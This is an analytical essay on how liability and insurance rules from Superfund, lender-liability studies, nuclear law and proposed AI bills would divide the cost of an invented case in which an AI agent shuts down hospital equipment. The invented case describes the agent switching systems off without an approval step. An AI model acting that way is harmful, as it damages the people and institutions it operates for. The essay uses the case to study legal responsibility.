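The product bill has no rule for orphan shares. If the cloud company is liable and the hospitals collect everything from the developer, the developer ends up paying $943 million if the court spreads the deployer's share and $1.02 billion if it does not. A legislature that uses the bill should add a rule, because the companies could otherwise dispute who pays the $77 million difference.

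### Moving the cost by contract

Two sentences in section 107(e) of CERCLA seem to contradict each other. The U.S. Code first provides that no indemnity can "transfer" liability from an owner, an operator or any other liable person, and then that nothing in the section bars an agreement "to insure, hold harmless, or indemnify" a party to it. Most courts reconcile them by letting companies divide the cost among themselves while each remains liable under the statute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cyprus Amax Minerals Co. v. CBS Operations Inc.*

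Suppose the software firm had promised to indemnify the developer. Under a rule like section 107(e), the hospitals could still collect from the developer, which could then claim the money back from the software firm. But a software firm that cannot pay its own $360 million cannot pay the developer's $660 million either, so the promise would be worthless when the developer most needed it.

Both model bills would void that promise altogether, but a developer could still agree to indemnify its cloud company or its customers. The catastrophic-harm bill would also let one frontier developer indemnify another, but the product bill would not.

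The catastrophic-harm bill may also void more contracts than its drafters intended. It voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier AI developer, which includes insurance policies. Read literally, the ban would leave developers unable to enforce their own liability insurance. The product bill avoids this problem by banning only indemnity promises from companies in the model's value chain, and CERCLA avoids it by expressly protecting agreements to insure.

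The Future of Life Institute justifies the ban by asserting that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with little ability to test the models. It cites no such contracts in either bill, and the agreements between the largest AI companies and their cloud providers are mostly confidential. Technology suppliers do often cap their liability, for example at a year's fees. Such a cap doesn't bind the hospitals, which never signed the contract, but it could greatly reduce what the software firm recovers from the developer. If the firm paid the developer $1 million a year and then sued for contribution, the developer might argue that it owed at most $1 million. The product bill would probably defeat that argument, because it also voids contract terms that limit claims under the bill.

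The complete ban in either bill would prevent a large bank from taking on the risk in return for a lower price, even if it could test the model thoroughly and pay for any damage. LawAI, a legal research group, suggested a milder rule to Senate leaders, with joint and several liability for AI harms and "some limitations" on powerful developers' use of indemnities. Congress could, for instance, void an indemnity only if the company that gave it had no realistic way to examine the model or to pay.

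### Two academic methods

The 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% are invented because no accepted method produces such numbers for AI. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing responsibility according to human intentions. Hilbert, a communication scholar who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, argues that every AI system results from layers of deliberate choices. Someone sets the objective, someone trains the model, someone deploys it, a user instructs it, and someone is responsible for monitoring it. Under this proposal, the more specifically a party intended the output, or the more clearly it should have foreseen that kind of harm, the larger its share.

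Hilbert offers Superfund as a working model for systems that several companies built. Citing *Burlington Northern*, Hilbert says each contributing company owes only its own share of the bill unless it can prove otherwise. This default is wrong. Under CERCLA, when a harm is indivisible, each party is liable for the whole bill unless it can prove that a smaller share is justified. On Hilbert's version, the cloud company would start out owing $120 million, and the hospitals would lose the insolvent deployer's $360 million. Under CERCLA, the cloud company would start out owing $1.2 billion, and the hospitals would lose nothing as long as one of the companies could pay. Elsewhere in the paper, Hilbert accepts joint and several liability for harms that cannot be cleanly separated, so the mistake affects the Superfund comparison more than the rest of the argument.

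The layers help in listing who decided what, and Hilbert sensibly warns against treating them as independent events and multiplying their probabilities, a mistake close to the one in the railroads' formula. But the list includes investors among those who might have set the objective, and it has no obvious place for a company that only supplies chips. Intentions are also hard to turn into percentages when nobody intended the result. The maintenance company gave the most specific instruction, to fit a year's work into a month, but it probably knew the least about how the model might respond.

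Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents cannot be defendants, and the user can say that nobody told them to copy anything. Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. The court would then put these findings into a causal graph, which shows what led to what, to trace responsibility back to developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users.

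In a graph of the hospital case, arrows would lead to each shutdown from the model's tendency to switch things off, the product's lack of an approval step, and the maintenance company's passwords. The cloud company's arrow would lead only to the shutdowns after the telephone call. The graph would help a court see which losses were divisible and which claims needed testing, for example by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same task.

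The arrows alone don't determine the shares, though. If a shutdown needed all three of the other companies' contributions, the three are equal as causes. The Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. For three equally necessary parties, it gives a third each, or $400 million of the $1.2 billion if the cloud company is left out. To put 55% on the developer and 5% on the maintenance company, a court still has to judge how badly each behaved.

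### What it costs to divide a bill

Companies at Superfund sites have spent heavily on arguing over who pays. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, they incur legal costs in dividing the clean-up bill among themselves, settling with the government and fighting claims. Researchers call these transaction costs.

RAND's *Fixing Superfund* estimated that transaction costs made up 32% of what liable parties had spent by 1991 at sites on the National Priorities List. For insurers, the figure was 88% of spending between 1986 and 1989. Overall, 36% of about $11.3 billion in private spending, or roughly $4 billion, went on transaction costs instead of clean-up. These figures come from the programme's early years, when legal work had been under way for longer than clean-up. Acton, Dixon and colleagues (1992) cautioned in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* that the picture might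 become accurate only as more sites reached the later stages of clean-up. RAND expected the private sector's final figure to be between 23% and 31%.

At those rates, paying the hospitals $1.2 billion would cost the companies and their insurers another $360 million to $540 million. The real figure could well be lower, because the hospitals' case involves four companies and at most a year of computer logs, whereas some Superfund cases involve decades of missing paperwork. But each company would need experts to argue about why a model behaved as it did, and they might disagree as much as groundwater experts do.

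The catastrophic-harm bill would avoid much of this expense, because the hospitals would have one obvious company to sue, and it would have few others to pursue under the bill. The saving comes partly from exempting the software firm, which could have prevented the whole loss by adding an approval step.

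## What happens when the liable company cannot pay?

A court can order a software firm to pay $360 million, but nobody can collect more than the firm has. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Even before any accident, a company has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond the point at which it would go bankrupt.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only its own $50 billion, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm and save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. Strict liability would make the developer easier to sue, but it would not change this result, because the developer still could not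 pay more than $50 billion.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Alphabet or Microsoft could probably survive a bill the size of Katrina's, but no company could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

In hazardous waste cases, the EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it had claimed, according to *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020).

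### Subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*

Akey and Appel used the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Bestfoods* to test whether plants pollute more when the law better protects their parent companies from liability. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely could have. Others required grounds to pierce the corporate veil. The ruling greatly reduced parents' risk of liability in the first group of circuits, which contained about half the plants in the study.

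The researchers compared the two groups using the EPA's records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemical, so that one company's bad year or a general move away from one solvent would not distort the result.

In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution at plants in the first group rose by 5–9% relative to the others. These plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to their equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution apparently came from weaker prevention rather than higher production. The effect appeared mainly in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where a parent's protection from liability matters most.

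*Bestfoods* also slightly widened parents' liability in the second group of circuits, where a parent could now be liable for running a plant itself. Some of the gap may come from plants in those circuits becoming more careful. Owners would still be responding to liability, but the effect of protection alone would be smaller than the headline figure.

The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill would protect a developer's parent company in much the same way, unless the parent had day-to-day authority over the models. If the bill were enacted, some parents would probably spend less on safety at subsidiaries that are short of money. The size of this effect is harder to predict from chemical plants. A chemical plant produces waste routinely and saves money every year it goes without better equipment. An AI catastrophe would be rare, and a parent whose subsidiary caused one might lose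 its reputation and customers as well as the subsidiary.

A later study found a larger association. Each additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This does not show that the layers caused the pollution, since companies may have put plants that were already their dirtiest under the most layers.

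### Lenders after 1996

Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied the 1996 act of Congress that protected lenders by ending the *Fleet Factors* test for them. That test had applied in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Bellon compared factories in those states with factories in the rest of the country, before and after the act passed.

Once their lenders were safer, factories in the three states increased on-site pollution by 13.7% relative to those in the other states and were about 18% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. Production did not change. Pollution rose more at firms with heavy debts and firms close to bankruptcy, which lenders have most reason to watch. A 2026 revision of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* estimates that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7%.

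The affected group has only three states, so something else that happened in the South in 1996 could explain the result. Bellon also checked chimney emissions, which CERCLA does not cover, and found no change, which makes a general regional cause less likely.

These results weaken the lenders' main objection to *Fleet Factors*, that liability would lead them to ignore hazards such as leaking drums. Some may have done so, but on balance borrowers polluted less while their lenders were at risk of liability. The results also give reason for caution about the protected list proposed for compute owners. The 1996 law let lenders inspect a site and demand a clean-up as often as they liked, but pollution still rose, so permission to monitor did not replace the fear of having to pay.

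Investors often create a separate company to own a single data-centre campus. Suppose such a company has a $12 billion mortgage on buildings worth $15 billion. In bankruptcy, the lender has first claim on the buildings, so victims could collect at most $3 billion, and probably less in a forced sale. A rule that made owners of compute liable simply for owning it would encourage cloud companies to put their chips into companies like this.

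Making the lender liable might not help much. A bank can send an engineer to count drums, but a lender to the building company at Abilene would have to monitor OpenAI through both the building company and Oracle, and could hardly judge a safety test even then. Bellon's findings apply better to a bank or investor that finances a developer directly and can require outside testing as a condition of funding. But the 2026 revision found that lenders facing more liability offered loans on worse terms, which would hurt new developers most.

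### Moving dangerous work to small firms

A large company can also limit its liability by leaving dangerous work to a smaller one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after workers are exposed. By the time anyone sues, a small company may have closed and paid out its profits. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. They concluded that large firms might be spinning off hazardous work on a significant scale.

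The evidence is suggestive at best. Liability can also raise prices and so attract new firms that intend to pay their debts. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state versions of Superfund, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution affects which states adopt it.

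For AI, this kind of escape is easier for deployers than for developers. Training a leading model costs far too much for a small firm, so a developer can't easily hand that work to one. But it can leave the riskiest uses to small companies that build on its model, like the software firm in the invented case. AI damage also tends to appear within days or weeks, which gives a firm less time to close before anyone sues, but a firm that never had much money can avoid paying without closing.

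### Proof of funds in advance

Before a hazardous-waste facility accepts waste, RCRA requires its operator to estimate the cost of closing the site safely and show that the money will be available, for instance through a trust fund, a bond, a bank's letter of credit or insurance. The facility also needs liability cover of at least $1 million for each sudden accident, and landfills need $3 million for each slow leak. A company with strong finances can pass a financial test instead, but this is less reliable because the company may have lost its wealth by the time the site closes.

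The best evidence that such rules work comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas required drillers to buy insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves, and insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers barely changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the business. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), the study behind that summary, found that most of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

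An insurance requirement could lead the software firm to make its agent safer even though the firm could never pay $1.2 billion itself. If the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing that loss, an insurer covering the whole amount would charge at least $1.2 million a year. If a $50,000 approval step removed nine-tenths of the risk, the expected annual loss would fall to $120,000, and the firm could save about $1 million a year in premiums. The firm gets this saving only if the insurer can tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-10,000 risk. Texas insurers could estimate such risks from drilling records, but AI insurers mostly cannot do so yet.

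The Texas rule also favoured large companies, which was mostly a gain in the oil industry because large firms polluted less. A similar rule for AI might push out careful start-ups along with careless ones and leave deployment to a few companies.

### A public fund for orphan sites

Some polluters are bankrupt before anyone finds the waste. Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) quotes the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet as saying, "If the money is gone, the money is gone." The Superfund trust fund lets the EPA clean up a site when the polluter is unknown or cannot pay. Taxes on businesses that use hazardous substances originally paid for the fund, but they lapsed at the end of 1995, and by 2020 the Treasury was paying, as Akey and Appel describe. Congress has since revived taxes on chemicals and petroleum.

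A fund like this makes sure someone does the cleanup, but it does little to prevent pollution, because a careful factory pays the same tax on its chemicals as a careless one. Like the rest of CERCLA, it doesn't cover private losses, so an AI fund designed the same way might restore a city's computer systems but leave the hospitals to pay for new scanners themselves.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear law settles in advance who will pay and where the money will come from. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a commercial reactor takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of money behind that promise:

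- each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most the market offers;
- if damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay equal shares of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor.

The second layer comes to about $15 billion. With a 5% surcharge, the total available for one accident is about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its insurance in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

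If a reactor accident caused the hospitals' $1.2 billion loss, the site's insurer would pay the first $500 million and the operators of the 95 reactors would owe about $7.4 million per reactor. After a much larger accident, collecting the full second layer would take more than six years, because operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year.

The industry has never had to use the second layer. Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, cost the insurers about $71 million. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since reactor owners do not insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The Congressional Research Service notes that damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed $90 billion, while the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get certain and fairly quick payment,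 which an ordinary lawsuit may not provide.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable. Trout argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, and that victims would lose little compensation if the cap were well above what developers could pay anyway. Compulsory insurance would also correct for optimism. The developers most likely to lead the field are those that most underestimate its dangers, and premiums would make them pay for distant risks now.

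Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Insurers would have to pool their money because the risks are so large, and without competitors they could afford to fund safety research and inspect developers. Nuclear plant owners already inspect one another through an industry institute, which once got a utility's chief executive removed by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings the utility had ignored.

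The comparison is weaker in two ways. A reactor's owner runs the plant where the accident happens, whereas a developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to a hospital's cooling system. If only the developer could be liable, the software firm would have little reason to add an approval step unless the developer or its insurer insisted on one. The AI industry also has far fewer members. Ten developers paying at the nuclear rate would raise about $2.1 billion, enough to cover the hospitals. Each would have to pay $20 billion to raise $200 billion, the level above which Trout doubts that a higher cap would lead to more care.

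### Making rivals pay

Friedman would leave developers' liability uncapped. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula using figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the state funds through which insurance companies pay the customers of a failed insurer.

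Suppose five developers are worth $50 billion each, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. After one such loss, the developer responsible would pay $50 billion and the other four would pay up to $200 billion between them. The expected payment for that developer's risk rises from $0.5 billion to at most $2.5 billion, a quarter of the expected harm. Its rivals pay all of the increase. The developer taking the risk has no more to lose from its own accident than before, so the scheme makes it safer only if the others can put pressure on it.

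Each of the five developers would expect to pay about $2 billion for accidents caused by the other four, so they would want to monitor one another. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on common standards and pay for outside audits. But developers keep their models and test results secret from competitors, who can't object to tests they don't know about. The scheme would need to include a right of inspection, probably through a neutral auditor.

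Agreements between competitors create an obvious risk of collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would be a mistake, because five companies allowed to coordinate on safety could also agree to delay cheap models or set standards that no newcomer can meet. A narrower exemption could cover only agreements that a regulator had approved.

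It also seems unfair to charge a careful developer for a reckless one's accident. Friedman answers that safer companies would pay less, but the suggested formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure size. A large developer with excellent testing could therefore owe more than a small one with none. To charge safer companies less, the formula would need to include audit results or past incidents.

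Making rivals pay creates little moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when others will pay, if they pay only after the developer responsible has lost everything. That developer still has as much to lose as it does now. Friedman worries, though, that bankruptcy could destroy a company doing valuable safety work, and considers letting payments start earlier, perhaps as loans that the company must repay. Earlier payments would increase the moral hazard. The greater risk is that one accident bankrupts all five developers. An annual limit on payments, like the nuclear industry's, would reduce that risk but slow compensation.

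### The proposed AI Superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) models its proposal on a Vermont law, which is quite different from the federal Superfund that the proposal is named after. The Vermont law charges large fossil-fuel companies for part of what climate change costs the state. It covers companies that caused more than a billion tonnes of emissions over about two decades, and each pays in proportion to its contribution, whether or not it was careless.

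Under an AI version, a state that spent public money recovering from a wave of cyberattacks could charge part of the cost to the developers whose models made the attacks easier. Frazier would also charge large companies that replaced workers quickly, to help pay for retraining and support. The proposal's main attraction is that the state would not have to trace each attack to one model, which victims of scattered harms can rarely do.

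The scheme's main weakness is that AI has no common unit for measuring each company's share of the harm. Emissions give a reasonable measure for climate damage because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. Frazier notes that a handful of companies dominate the AI market, but a popular model with strong safeguards may have helped fewer attackers than an obscure one without any. Charging by market share would make the careful developer pay for attacks that the other developer's model helped carry out. Frazier accepts that the scheme depends on fair and accurate shares, and that companies may challenge such laws for penalising conduct that was legal at the time or for denying them due process.

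The table shows how each remedy would work in a version of the invented case where the software firm is the only company at fault and has $20 million.

| Remedy | What the hospitals could collect of their $1.2 billion |
|---|---|
| None | $20 million |
| Proof of $100 million in insurance | Up to $120 million |
| Public fund like Superfund | $20 million, unless the fund covers private losses |
| Nuclear-style rule | All of it, from the developer, its insurers and any industry pool, if the shutdowns count as a catastrophe |
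| Shared residual liability | $20 million, because the software firm is not a frontier developer |
| AI Superfund | $20 million; the state could recover its own emergency spending |

### What insurers will cover

Proof of funds and the nuclear model both need insurers to sell cover, and many are becoming less willing to do so. For years ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers worry about one error repeating itself. For example, a faulty camera system on a production line can approve thousands of bad products before anyone notices. Insurers also have little history from which to set a price.

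In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG4047, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system or trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code.

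If the software firm's policy contained that form, its insurer would almost certainly refuse to pay for the hospitals' scanners. The maintenance company might have the same problem, even though it only used the product. It could argue that the damage arose from its own decision to hand over the passwords, but the insurer would answer that nothing would have switched off without the agent.

Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional liability policies. But Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. A business with such a policy may well be covered, but it could have to fight its insurer to get paid.

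For the largest developers, the problem is that no insurance policy may be big enough. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay (reported in Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss only slightly larger than the hospitals'. Anthropic also discloses uncapped indemnities in the prospectus.

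*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the government should help build an AI insurance market, partly because businesses will hesitate to use AI they cannot insure. Nuclear power offers one model. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but Congress made reactor owners buy separate cover and help pay for one another's accidents. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI, and Congress has not required anyone to provide the cover those exclusions remove.
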